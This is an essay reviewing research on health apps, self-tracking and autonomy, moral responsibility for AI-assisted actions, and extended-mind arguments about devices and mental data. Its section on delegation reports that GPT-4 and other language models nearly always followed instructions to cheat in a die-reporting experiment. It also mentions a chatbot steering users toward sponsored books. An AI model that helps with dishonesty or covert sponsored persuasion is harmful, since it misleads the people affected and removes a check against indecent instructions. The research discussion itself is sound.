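### Choice, interactivity and motivation

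Designers often try to support autonomy by letting users adjust an app, and users seem to like this. In *Engaging Users in the Behavior Change Process With Digitalized Motivational Interviewing*, a feasibility test of the Precious app, participants valued being able to choose content and change their daily step goal. One thought the adjustable goal was smarter than the one in their current app, which seemed to be fixed at 10,000 steps.

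Bol, Høie and colleagues (2019), in *Customization in mobile health apps*, tested whether such choices make a difference. Self-determination theory suggests that people who customise an app will feel more in control of it and have more motivation of their own. In an experiment with 203 people, customisation had neither effect, and it strengthened the intention to exercise only among people with a high need for autonomy.

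That exception is plausible, since someone who hates being told what to do may find a fixed goal off-putting. But customisation didn't make people in general feel more in control, so it is unclear why it helped this group. Intending to exercise also doesn't mean that someone will. The result gives designers a reason to offer customisation to people who want it, but not to expect it to do much for everyone else.

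Bellur and DeVoss (2018), in *Apps and Autonomy*, got more encouraging results from a survey of 513 American users of health apps. People who found their apps more interactive, a measure that included responsiveness, were more likely to use them for enjoyment or because they valued doing so (a correlation of 0.44). They were slightly less likely to use them because of outside pressure (−0.13).

Bellur and DeVoss suggest that interactivity increases self-directed motivation, which in turn makes people intend to keep using the apps. To estimate this, they calculated an indirect effect,

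indirect effect = $a \times b$,

where $a$ is how much motivation rises with each extra point of interactivity, and $b$ is how much intention rises with each extra point of motivation among people who find their apps equally interactive. The result was 0.11. They also tried the reverse order, in which motivated people see their apps as more interactive and therefore intend to keep using them, and got 0.12. A survey taken at a single time can't show which order is right.

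This survey measured users' intentions to continue using health apps, and continued use benefits an app's maker whether or not users become healthier. Bellur and DeVoss recommend notifications and reward points to encourage frequent check-ins. Their data do link frequent tracking with self-directed motivation, but rewarding check-ins with points could easily increase tracking without increasing that motivation. People who used the apps for their own reasons were also somewhat more likely to report outside pressure (0.28), so it would be a mistake to divide users into self-directed and pressured groups.

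For some people, just having an app to turn to restores a feeling of control. In *Willing and unwilling digital cyborg assemblages*, Van Der Poll, Coetzee and Bantjes (2023) held 15 focus groups with 51 South African students who said they had experienced mental health problems. The students described mental illness as a loss of control and hoped that apps would help them regain some of it. One said that choosing an app made her feel in control even if the app didn't work, because she could try something else later.

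She is right that she controls the choice, but that is different from controlling the illness. The students also described having more substantial control with an app, since they could decide when to get help and how much to reveal. Their university offered free counselling, usually after a wait of one or two weeks, but several found it frightening to sit opposite a psychologist and be looked at. This control is a real gain if the app helps or leads them to a counsellor, but less of one if they use it to put off treatment they need. The focus groups can't show which happens, and some students were describing apps they had never used.

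One of these students asked what gave an app's makers "the right to tell me how to better myself", and others asked whether mental health professionals had approved the apps.

### Tracking felt control from day to day

Some researchers want health apps to measure their users' sense of agency and adjust to it. An app might, for example, send fewer notifications when that sense seemed unstable. Shirai, Sugisaki and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile App–Based Tracking of Daily Explicit and Implicit Sense of Agency*, tested whether phones could be used to measure it. They asked 100 adults in Japan to do a set of tasks up to three times a day for three months. Participants rated three statements, such as "I am in full control of what I do", for a total score between 3 and 45. They then did a version of the clock task that measures intentional binding.

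The analysis covered 13,391 pairs of scores. Ratings fell by 0.008 points a day, or less than one point over three months. Ratings rose by about two points among people in their fifties. The ratings were not reliably related to the clock scores.

This result adds little evidence that the feeling and the judgement of agency are separate, because the task produced practically no binding. The average clock score was 0.02 on a scale from −30 to 30. In the active version, participants pressed a button to start the clock and then noted when its colour changed, so they may not have felt that they had caused the change. If the task failed to measure agency, its scores would be unrelated to the ratings even if the feeling and the judgement were closely connected.

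The study is more useful as a warning to designers against relying on daily clock scores. Lasting differences between people accounted for 77% of the variation in ratings but only 2% in clock scores, and one day's clock score barely predicted the next day's. An app that cut back its notifications whenever this score dropped would mostly be responding to noise. Occasionally asking users about control would be more reliable, although their answers would reflect a considered judgement.

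Shirai and colleagues gave participants no health goal or advice, so the small decline in ratings is not evidence either way about whether health apps make people feel less in control. They contrast the decline with a 2022 study by Roberto Legaspi and colleagues, in which people recorded their meals and their ratings rose over more than a month. Working towards a goal with an app may increase people's sense of control, or people who keep up a food diary may feel in control because they are succeeding. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to an app with a goal and others to the same app without one.

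### From motivation to behaviour

*Self-nudging toward physical activity* (Bakker, Toyama and colleagues, 2026) is a study of people who arrange their own surroundings to make exercise more likely, for example by downloading an app that sets challenges or keeping dumbbells in the office. This is close to Wagner's idea of a volitional aid, because the person who receives the nudge also chose it.

Nudges from other people have a mixed record at work. Bakker's team cites a 2022 review which found that only 54% of 26 workplace interventions were effective. These included floor arrows pointing to the stairs. One possible reason is that employees see such nudges as paternalistic. Self-nudges should avoid this problem, and people can fit them to their own habits.

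Bakker and colleagues developed a ten-item questionnaire to measure self-nudging and gave it to 1,540 Japanese employees, 716 of whom answered again three months later. Those who nudged themselves more also reported more physical activity. They had better well-being and less strain at the second survey, apparently because they were fitter and had more energy. This held after the researchers accounted for the earlier levels.

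This is fairly good evidence that self-nudging is associated with health, but employees chose whether to nudge themselves, and people who already like exercise are probably more likely to keep dumbbells in the office. Apps were only one of many methods, so the results support the general idea of choosing one's own prompts more strongly than they support any app.

Trials of devices have been less encouraging. In 2016 Jakicic and colleagues concluded from a trial of young adults trying to lose weight that devices that track activity and give feedback might have no advantage over standard programmes. Whether trackers work is a separate question from how they affect autonomy. A person may look at a week of step counts, decide that they walk enough, and change nothing, but they now have a better reason for walking as much as they do.

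### How people deal with prompts

*I guess I was surprised by an app telling an adult* (2021) reports interviews with eight physically active British adults who used a fitness band or smartwatch for the first time, for four to six weeks. They noticed the device's prompts, weighed them against what they were doing, and often ignored them. One man walked over 22,000 steps in the hills and got reminders to move while he was resting the next day. He ignored them because the device took no account of the walk.

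Prompts bothered these participants most when they couldn't work out the reason for them. When one man's watch suggested a breathing exercise, he wondered whether his heart was beating too fast, and checking made it beat faster. Another began to doubt his own sense of how well he had slept. A third found that praise for a record day of exercise made her more likely to reward herself with a beer or a big meal.

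These eight people didn't behave like the automatic users in Madary's argument. But they were already fit and had little need for a tracker. The researchers had also supplied the devices and asked them to leave the prompts on, and people find it easier to ignore advice they didn't ask for.

Duus, Cooray and Page (2018), in *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency*, interviewed eight British women who had used a tracker for at least six months. These women relied on their devices much more. One said that when her tracker showed a good night's sleep after what had felt like a bad one, she believed the tracker and felt she had no excuse to be tired. Another used to go running at ten at night to beat other people in a step competition, and said it had started to interfere with her life. (The interviewers specifically asked every participant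 about guilt, which may have brought out more of it.)

The same kind of device had the opposite effect on Sofia, a participant in the study. She worked, looked after dogs and horses, and felt she ought to go to the gym as well. Her tracker showed that she regularly exceeded her targets by a wide margin, so she stopped worrying. Another participant, Joanna, gave up her tracker but kept the active routine it had helped her establish.

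Several women also changed how their trackers affected them. Mary called her first tracker a "relentless task master" and stopped using it. She came to see her second as an ally after setting easier goals, tracking fewer things and looking at the data less often. Others set low targets to receive congratulations, or entered fewer calories than they had eaten.

Mary's changes show autonomy over time. She kept the goal of being healthy, rejected the first tracker's approach to it, and was able to act on that decision. Entering false calories is harder to assess, because it shows that users have some control over the device but also that some would rather enter false data than change a target they disliked. Paula, another participant, wanted her tracker to be stricter, like "a scary, sort of, army person". An app's strictness doesn't determine whether it is compatible with autonomy, because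 some people want a strict app and can stop using it when they like.

### Support or discipline

Ethicists disagree about whether tracking gives people more autonomy over their health. Some accept that information about sleep or exercise may improve people's decisions, and that reminders may help them carry those decisions out, but argue that autonomy also requires real opportunities to act. An app's advice to cook fresh food and go to the gym adds no options for someone who has no time to cook and no money for the gym, and the daily record of missed targets may make them blame themselves.

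No app could be expected to fix poverty, and a person with few options can still choose among them for their own reasons. But companies advertise trackers as a way to reach health goals, and the same tracker may do much more for one user than for another. An app would support more of the choices open to people with few options if it let them replace the gym with ten minutes of exercise at home.

The same critics worry that trackers influence how people decide as well as what they know. Trackers come with targets and warnings, which imply that users should always choose the healthier option. The essayist David Sedaris wrote in 2014 about a Fitbit that at first led him to add 3,000 steps to a day of 12,000. Eventually he was walking 60,000 steps a day, about 25 miles. When the device died he felt free, but he ordered a new one five hours later. He is a humorist, so this isn't a case report,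 but it illustrates the worry well. The device helped him walk more, as he wanted, but the purpose of the walking eventually became unclear.

The sociologist Deborah Lupton describes self-tracking as a form of self-surveillance, in which people learn to look at their own bodies as a health official might, and then invite friends to watch too. On this view, what companies call empowerment is discipline, because users work hard to meet a standard that others have set.

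Others reply that both sides see users unrealistically, as either perfectly rational consumers or dupes, and that researchers should look at what people do with their data. Members of the Quantified Self, a community of self-trackers, often design their own measures. After her mother died unexpectedly, one woman built a spreadsheet to record her grief. She avoided ordinary mood trackers because they seemed designed to "track away the sadness", and she wanted room to grieve at her own pace. She was watching herself closely, but she had chosen the standard herself and was resisting the usual expectations about how long grief should last.

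People who build their own spreadsheets and present them at conferences are unusual, and most users accept whatever categories an app provides. Still, the example shows that self-surveillance and autonomy are compatible. Athletes and dieters have long imposed discipline on themselves. Critics should worry instead about standards that users would reject if they thought about them, or that users can't change. Mary could change hers, but the women who believed their trackers' sleep scores over their own experience may have found it harder, because they no longer trusted the feelings that might have led them to disagree.

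### Advice with something to sell

Users have less chance to judge a standard if they don't realise that it serves someone else. Some health apps mix advertising into their advice. In the Dutch recipe app MealMatch, which a health insurer's online platform promoted, dieticians explained why each dish was healthy. One recipe had a piece below it, in the same font and layout, about a man who wanted everyone to eat fish once a week, with a link to a shop that sold fish. A user of Garmin's app could go from a graph of their steps, through a "read more" link, to a clinic's tips on healthy working habits, which included an offer of a $40 sleep programme.

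The objection to both advertisements is that someone reading health advice isn't thinking like a customer, so they may never ask whether the fish is overpriced or whether free advice on sleep would work as well. The advertisements may still be harmless, since fish and sleep are good for most people.

Some ethicists divide autonomy into three requirements: people decide for themselves which of their desires to act on (independence), those desires are truly their own (authenticity), and they have an adequate range of options. They apply these requirements to an imaginary user, Ella, who often collapses on the sofa after work and feels guilty about not exercising. Her app has detected this. One evening it shows her advice about yoga with a discount on a yoga magazine, and she subscribes. She may not have noticed that she was making a purchase (independence), she may want the magazine only because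 she feels guilty (authenticity), and she may never have considered a free class nearby (options).

The charge about authenticity is the hardest to prove. Ella already wanted to exercise, and guilt can be a person's own judgement of how they live. If she later uses the magazine and is glad of it, the desire seems to be hers. The timing is easier to criticise, because the app presents the offer when she is least likely to think it over. This could be tested by showing the same offer on a Saturday morning, clearly marked as an advertisement. If far fewer people like Ella accepted it, the company would have been profiting from their weak moments.

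This kind of influence can also grow over time. An app has little data about a user when it is installed, but after a year of recording their meals, runs and poor sleep, it may be able to predict when they will buy something. The consent they gave at installation therefore covers less and less of what the app can do.

To find out how people view these practices, researchers surveyed 1,029 people, a representative sample of Dutch mobile users.

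| | Health app users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that developers' main interest is improving users' health | 38.1% | 26.7% |
| Scepticism about mixing health and commercial content (1 to 7) | 4.10 | 4.81 |
| Belief that the apps intend to manipulate (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 4.30 |
| Agree that personalised advertisements are more persuasive than general ones | 62.0% | 47.5% |
| Agree that personalised advertisements are better able to influence their own behaviour | 43.9% | 35.5% |

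Most users didn't agree that developers mainly want to improve their health. But they were less suspicious of companies' motives than non-users were, even though more of them thought that personalised advertising could affect what they did. Using the apps may make people more trusting, or suspicious people may avoid installing them. Either way, the people who see the mixed content are less wary of it than the people who don't.

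The survey measured attitudes, not how often people bought something without realising that they were reading an advertisement. General suspicion also does little to help users recognise a particular recipe as advertising, because they may know that the company wants to make money and still believe that John is just a man who likes fish.

### One app in three settings

Even an app with no advertising can affect autonomy differently depending on how someone came to use it. Suppose an app counts steps, has a goal of 8,000 a day, and sends a reminder at eight in the evening to anyone who is short. Ana chose it herself. Ben's doctor prescribed it for his blood pressure. Carla's insurer takes £20 off her monthly premium if she reaches the goal on 20 days. (All three are invented, but some insurers do reward customers for activity that a tracker has recorded.)

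| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the goal | Ana | Ben and his doctor, if they discuss it | The insurer |
| Cost of ignoring a reminder | A missed walk | A missed walk and perhaps an awkward appointment | A missed walk and up to £20 |
| Lowering the goal to 5,000 | She changes a setting | He asks his doctor | She loses the discount |
| Entering false steps | She fools only herself | He could mislead his doctor about his treatment | She takes money dishonestly |

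Ana has the most control over the app, though she may not use it well. She could choose a goal that is too hard and feel guilty every evening, as some of the women with trackers did. But she can respond as Mary did without anyone else's agreement.

Bellur and DeVoss treat a doctor's recommendation as an outside influence rather than self-directed motivation. That distinction seems too simple in Ben's case. If he understands why walking matters for his blood pressure and wants to lower it, the goal can become his own even though the doctor suggested it. He also has someone to ask when a prompt makes no sense, unlike the participants who received unexplained breathing reminders. But he might agree because it is hard to refuse a doctor, or hide his bad weeks because he knows the doctor will see his data. A doctor could reduce both risks by offering other treatments and letting Ben decide which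 data to share.

For Carla, the consequences of ignoring a reminder change during the month. In a 30-day month she can miss ten days without losing anything, so she can ignore the reminder early on. If she reaches the last evening with 19 successful days, that one walk is worth £20, and she may go out with a sore knee or a fever. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudges, excluded from their definition anything that significantly changes people's financial incentives. For someone on a tight budget, Carla's reminder on that last evening would not be a nudge in their sense, although it has the same wording as Ana's.

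Carla may still be acting autonomously. If she already wanted to walk more, the discount may simply help her do it. But it matters a great deal whether she can afford to turn it down. A well-paid customer can treat earning the £20 as a game, while someone who needs it for food has to do the walking or go without. Critics of workplace wellness schemes make the same point about employees whose premiums depend on their step counts, and doubt that taking part is always voluntary.

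All three might report feeling equally in control of their walking, and Carla might even score highest because her efforts bring a visible reward. A better comparison of their autonomy would look at what happens when each decides, for a good reason, to do something else. Ana can simply rest, Ben has to explain himself, and Carla faces a penalty.

### Assistants that can hold a conversation

Many complaints about trackers arise because the devices lack information about the user's circumstances. The man who had walked in the hills couldn't tell his device why he was resting. With an AI health assistant, he could mention the walk and ask for a different plan, or ask why it had suggested a breathing exercise. If the answers were accurate, he would have more actual control over the advice and better grounds for accepting or rejecting it, and Ana could get from an assistant some of what Ben gets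 from his doctor.

Being able to argue with an assistant also gives users a new way to abandon a plan. Someone who is tired can usually find a reason not to exercise, and if the assistant always agreed, they would feel in control while giving up on their own goal. An assistant that never adjusted the plan, however, would be no better than a fixed step counter. The assistant would need to distinguish a sore knee from an excuse, which human trainers also find difficult, and users could help by deciding in advance which reasons should count.

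Conversation could also make hidden advertising in health apps more effective, as a chatbot's persuasion did for sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Those participants regularly read e-books, so they knew the subject well. People asking about a supplement or a sleep programme may be more careful because their health is at stake, but they are also less able to judge whether the recommendation is good. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same health assistant, adding a sponsor's product for only one group, and comparing what they bought.

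## Who answers for what a user and a tool do together

Someone who buys a useless supplement because a health assistant recommended it mostly harms themselves, but software can also lead its users to harm other people. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system to assess job applicants. She uses it so often and trusts it so readily that it meets the usual conditions for being part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity.

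The developer seems to be responsible if the embedded view is right and the system is only an outside influence on Janet, because she was using an opaque tool that somebody else had made. If the extended view is right, the system is part of her mind, so the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and people normally answer for what they decide. Clowes and colleagues support this second conclusion with the example of Anna, an architect who works out her designs with drawing software. Hardly anyone would credit those designs to the software's creator, since Anna is the one who knows how to use it and directs the work.

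### Blame for Janet, credit for Anna

Neither conclusion about Janet follows. A car is outside its driver's mind, but a driver who ignores a brake warning can't put all the blame on the manufacturer. People also aren't responsible for everything their brains produce. If someone says cruel things after a stranger has spiked their drink, we blame the stranger. By the same reasoning, a developer who supplied Janet with a biased part of her mind might be more responsible than one who sold her a bad tool.

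The argument from the extended view seems stronger than it is because it assumes that Janet generally accepts the system's assessments without question. That is a good reason to blame her, but it would be just as good a reason if the assessments came from a colleague.

What Janet and the developer knew, and what they could have done, matters much more. If the developer's own tests revealed the bias and it hid the results, Janet has little to answer for unless the pattern was obvious. If the developer told customers to compare results for men and women and she never did, she has a lot to answer for. If she asked the system to find people like the current staff, nearly all of whom were men, she is to blame for that instruction. The developer may be to blame too if it could easily have foreseen such requests, since blaming one of them more doesn't require blaming the other less.

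Credit works in a similar way. Anna deserves it on the embedded view too, just as painters get credit for their paintings although nobody thinks a brush is part of a painter's mind. If she had typed "a library for a small town" and accepted the first drawing, she would deserve very little credit, even if the software were as much a part of her as her visual cortex.

### Tools that change who can be responsible

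A tool may also affect whether its user is fit to be held responsible in the first place. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, adapt three conditions from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. A moral agent is someone who

1. can make free choices,
2. can deliberate about what they ought to do in the light of moral reasons, and
3. is motivated and able to act on that deliberation.

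They then describe six people whose devices help them meet one of these conditions or prevent them from meeting it. The devices are imaginary, but the technology for many of them exists.

| Person | Device | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mari, who has severe borderline personality disorder | A shirt that helps her control impulses | She can choose freely (condition 1) |
| Riku, who can't read other people's emotions | A helmet that recognises them | He can take those emotions into account (condition 2) |
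| Lisa, who is depressed | A pump that monitors her mood and boosts her motivation chemically | She can do what she has decided is right (condition 3) |
| Reko, who is overworked | An assistant that plans his days | It ends up making his choices (condition 1) |
| Jari, who wants a better memory | A memory enhancer that sometimes invents events | He reasons from false beliefs (condition 2) |
| Sari, who is tired of trying to be good | A "moral enhancer" that decides for her | She stops caring about doing right (condition 3) |

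Telakivi and colleagues add that these abilities come in degrees and may cover some situations but not others. Riku is presumably responsible for paying his rent with or without the helmet. But the helmet does affect whether others can fairly blame him for not noticing that he has upset someone. Even if he doesn't notice, a friend could tell him, or he could ask.

Their most realistic example is Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD. He sometimes has anxiety attacks in which his head feels "full of ants", and he bullies his teammates to relieve the anxiety. His coach praises him when he manages to stay calm and blames the condition when he doesn't. Then Ilari gets a smartwatch that detects the physical signs of an attack, buzzes and reminds him how to calm down. (Researchers built a similar wristband for children with ADHD in 2010.) His behaviour improves greatly. Does he deserve less credit for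 behaving well now that it takes less effort?

Ilari probably deserves less praise for willpower, but no less for wanting to treat his teammates well, since he wanted that all along. If he leaves the watch in his locker because he can't be bothered to charge it, and then attacks someone, his coach could reasonably blame him in a way that would have been unfair before he had the watch. The same is true of a driver who needs glasses and doesn't wear them. Telakivi and colleagues think the main benefit of the watch is that Ilari can meet ordinary standards of decency without the heroic effort he needed before.

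Reko's case is harder because he chose the assistant that took over his choices. Suppose it cancels his visit to a friend in hospital to make room for a meeting. He didn't decide to let his friend down, but he let software run his diary and may have noticed weeks ago that it was going too far. Telakivi and colleagues say that responsibility depends partly on whether users like Reko knew the risks when they started. They also warn that stopping may be difficult, since people can become dependent on such devices or lose abilities they no longer practise. Reko may therefore be less able to stop if he notices the problem late.

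Telakivi and colleagues notice that people tend to treat the two groups of cases differently. Mari and her shirt seem to make up one moral agent, whereas Reko seems to be an agent held back by a device. To explain this, they suggest that whatever gives someone the abilities of a moral agent is part of that agent. They treat what makes up a person's mind as a separate question, so Reko's assistant could be part of his thinking without being part of him as an agent.

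That is a sensible way to sort the cases, but it requires knowing whether a device supports responsibility before deciding whether it is part of the agent. Mari is then responsible because she can now control what she does, not because the shirt is part of her.

### Feeling responsible, being responsible and being liable

People's feelings of responsibility can be mistaken. A driver who hits a cyclist through no fault of their own may feel terrible for years, while someone who sends a cruel message drafted by a chatbot may feel nothing. Moral responsibility depends on what a person knew, intended and could have done. Legal liability depends on rules, which sometimes require people to pay for harm they aren't morally to blame for. In Britain and the United States, for example, an employer may be liable for a selection method that unintentionally puts women at a disadvantage, unless it can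 justify the method. Janet's employer could lose such a case although neither she nor the developer had been careless.

In the experiments by Didion and colleagues, people who started a movement on the screen without choosing its direction mostly denied having caused it. But if they had known that one of the two directions would hurt somebody, they would have been at least partly responsible for pressing the key, even if they hardly felt that they had caused the movement.

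Other people's judgements differ again. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had participants evaluate real people who had acted selfishly or generously, some after reading advice from an AI or a human. Participants could give up some of their own money to punish these people. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, they punished those advised to be selfish less and those advised to be generous more. They considered people who had followed selfish advice more responsible if it came from an AI than from a human, but didn't punish them more.

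Evaluators apparently thought that an AI adviser bears less of the responsibility than a human one. That seems right, since a human adviser can be ashamed of bad advice and an AI's developer is only distantly involved in any particular conversation. Courts have not been very sympathetic to people who blame the software. Leib and colleagues mention a lawyer who relied on AI tools and submitted documents containing false information, for which a judge recommended a $15,000 fine.

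### Leaving the machine to work out how

People who give a machine a goal and leave the method open may find it easier to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die. Each of 597 people saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave their instructions:

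- about 95% when they reported the rolls themselves
- about 75% when they wrote a rule saying what to report for each number
- about 50% when they chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine
- about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures.

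Vague instructions seem to make cheating easier, though the result for the dial looks more dramatic than it is. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the pattern held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial, and when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

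Köbis and colleagues suggest that this is because people can get the machine to cheat without telling it to lie. They are no less responsible for the cheating, though they may feel better about it. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct, so most people who picked a dishonest set probably had a good idea of what they would get. A manager who tells an AI agent to "hit the sales target whatever it takes" is in much the same position, and can't claim to be surprised if the agent misleads customers.

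In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't reliably ask for more from the machine than from the human. About half of the human agents told to cheat as much as possible refused, although they would have earned more by complying. But GPT-4 nearly always complied, and three other language models behaved similarly. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't stop it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often.

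If a company replaces a human assistant with software like this, it loses someone who might have refused an indecent instruction. The person giving the instructions then has more reason to check that what they ask for is decent, because nobody else will.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people who delegated to artificial agents became more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money tended to pick the one who would give away the least, so selfish delegation evidently didn't begin with AI.

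Software that behaves well could have drawbacks too. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them. Moral agents can increase cooperation at first, but they also change how well people with different preferences do. As a result, cooperative people can become rarer over time, and fewer people then want moral agents. Unlike Sari, the individuals in the model don't become less moral themselves. The model shows that this decline is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

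### Whether breaking a device is an assault

Users can also be victims when someone damages or steals their tools. If a phone is part of its owner's mind, smashing it may be more like attacking the owner than damaging their property. David Chalmers similarly writes, in a passage quoted by Autonomy, that if the extended mind thesis is right, stealing his phone is "more akin to assault" than to theft.

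Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, turn the idea into an argument:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties is personal assault.
2. Outside objects can partly make up a person's mental faculties if they are integrated in the right way.
3. Intentionally damaging such an object is therefore plausibly personal assault.

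Carter and Palermos say a person and an object have the right kind of integration when they continuously affect each other, as a writer and a laptop do while the writer drafts an essay. A phone number stored in a contact list doesn't qualify, because the list does nothing until someone looks at it. They imagine a hacker whose malicious program wrecks two laptops. One is brand new, and the other's owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit how they work. On this account, the hacker has assaulted the owner of the customized laptop but has only damaged the property of the other owner.

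The argument also needs the premise that whatever is part of someone's mind is part of the person. Spolaore (2026), in *From extended minds to extended persons*, argues that the extended mind thesis doesn't entail this, although the thesis's supporters should arguably accept the extra assumptions required. Step 1 also has weaker legal support than it seems to. Carter and Palermos cite a British judgment under which bodily injury includes injury to whatever is "responsible for his mental and other faculties". But the judgment is about parts of the victim's body, so it does little to help the owner of a laptop.

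A more basic objection is that calling the damage an assault may add nothing. Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that "extended assault" is either just a new name that follows from the extended mind thesis, or rests on the mistaken belief that the moral right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. This seems correct, since most writers would rather be shoved in a queue, which is assault, than have someone burn the only copy of a novel they had worked on for ten years, which is property damage.

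Carter and Palermos's best example is Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born seeing only in black and white. Since 2004 he has worn an "eyeborg", an antenna now fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. He persuaded the British passport authorities to let him wear it in his photograph by arguing that it was part of his body. At a demonstration in 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask us to suppose that they had damaged only the device, so that he heard the wrong colours afterwards. It would be very odd to treat that as mere damage to property.

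It would, but we can see why without settling where Harbisson's mind ends. The damage would have deprived him of a sense he had relied on for years, and the officers would have had to grab something attached to his head. Someone who holds the embedded view can count both as serious wrongs.

Carter and Palermos respond to the objection that people can replace devices but not body parts. They reply that bionic arms may one day be as good as natural ones and easy to replace, and that smashing one shouldn't then become a minor matter. They concede that damage to a laptop may not be very serious if its owner has backed everything up, but say that an attack on the backup would be. They also point to people with dementia or brain injuries who use their phones in place of memory. These replies make sense if how serious the wrong is depends on what the victim can no longer do, which again doesn't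 require the phone to be part of anyone's mind.

They conclude only that extended assault deserves serious consideration. The legal scholar Mala Chatterjee goes further in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, arguing that the law ought to regard unlawful interference with such objects as a violation of the body, similar to battery.

### Who may read a device

Reading someone's phone can reveal a great deal without damaging it. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction of a man whose phone the police had searched without a warrant after a traffic stop. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". Carter and Palermos see some sympathy for the idea of the extended mind in this remark. But the court could protect phones without deciding whether they can be part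 of a mind. Justice Samuel Alito gave the more ordinary reason that nobody could previously have carried so much information around on paper.

In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Palermos argues that if minds extend into devices, some information in those devices may be "mental data", which deserves the same protection as the contents of a brain. The law might forbid anyone but the user to read it under any circumstances, or companies might have to design devices so that nobody else could. Clowes and colleagues call the underlying principle "For My Eyes Only" and find several problems with it.

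People share information, so the same database could be part of many people's minds. An app about works of art, for example, might draw on DBpedia, a version of Wikipedia that computers can read. Giving each user a private copy would be pointless, because anyone could look at the public one. It could also make the information less reliable, since people find mistakes through public scrutiny.

Another difficulty is that a company can't obey the principle without knowing which files are parts of somebody's mind. That depends on how often a customer consults a file and whether they trust it. To find out, the company would have to watch its customers closely, which the principle was supposed to prevent.

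Removing names from the data doesn't solve the problem either. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company called Mass Analytica that keeps its promise to anonymise everything its users store. It then uses the data to train a system that predicts which types of voter are easy to influence, and tries to sway an election by influencing some of those users. No one at the company has read an identifiable person's thoughts, but the users would have good reason to be angry.

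*Equivocation and Impracticality in Spyridon Palermos' "Data, Metadata, Mental Data?"* (2023) objects that absolute protection would make evidence of child abuse unobtainable even with a warrant. It adds that many people would probably accept a search of the mind itself in such a case, if one were possible. Palermos recognises that preventing a terrorist attack, for instance, might justify an exception.

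Whether data counts as thought could matter a lot legally, because international human rights law protects freedom of thought absolutely but sometimes lets governments override privacy. In *The Autonomous Mind*, McCarthy-Jones (2019) therefore wants courts to treat diaries and internet searches as thought. The police could then not read a suspect's search history even with a warrant. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the fact that people use search engines to think, and a court might reasonably decide that some kinds of thinking deserve less than absolute protection.

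In *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, which discusses a later book by Palermos, Capriati (2026) denies that stored data and thoughts are alike. A walker caught on a mountain at night might rather lose their memory of the path than the phone that recorded it. Yet most people would find it worse to have their mind read than their phone. Capriati suggests this is because thoughts never fit perfectly into words, while everything on a phone is already text, pictures or sound.

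This may explain why mind-reading seems so disturbing, but it is a weak reason for protecting data less. A diary can be far more intimate than a passing thought. Even data that nobody wrote down can be revealing. White and Skorburg (2023), in *Why Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Needs "Mental Data"*, cite research that distinguished meals from binges and fasting using only when, where and with whom people ate. They conclude that a dieting app that uses such information may hold mental data. One could say more simply that the information needs strong protection because of what it reveals.

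A general rule protecting everything on personal devices would avoid most of these difficulties. The company wouldn't have to find out which files its customers think with. Customers could also still show their own files to a doctor or carer, which a strict reading of "For My Eyes Only" seems to rule out.

### How far a right to mental integrity would reach

Several legal documents protect the mind as well as the body. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, guarantees respect for everyone's "physical and mental integrity". None of these documents defines mental integrity. Ethicists broadly agree that it involves freedom from nonconsensual interference with one's mind, and most of them have focused on technologies that act on the brain.

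In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) consider how this right would change if the extended mind thesis were true, without arguing that it is. Suppose Otto says he wants to visit the museum, and someone immediately tears the page with its address out of his notebook. On the extended view, this could infringe his right to mental integrity in the same way as chemically altering Inga's memory would infringe hers. Tampering with someone's phone could also infringe the right. The right would cover far more than it does now, and brain technologies would no longer be a uniquely serious threat to it.

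Prisoners lose their phones, their homes and most of the other things they think with. Tesink and colleagues argue that if some of these are parts of prisoners' minds, imprisonment infringes their mental integrity directly, whether or not they suffer any further psychological harm. Imprisonment could then be as hard to justify as treating offenders' brains without their consent. But someone who is confident that prison is acceptable might conclude from the same comparison that compulsory brain treatment isn't as bad as it seemed. So even if we should treat brains and devices alike, we still have to decide whether to protect devices more or brains less.

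Tesink and colleagues also discuss the real case of Patient R, whose brain implant warned her of epileptic seizures. After several years, she felt that she couldn't separate her abilities from it. When the manufacturer ran into financial trouble, it made her have the implant taken out, and she was still distressed years later. On the extended view, the company removed part of her mind, but even on the usual view, the removal could infringe her right to mental integrity because of the anguish it caused.

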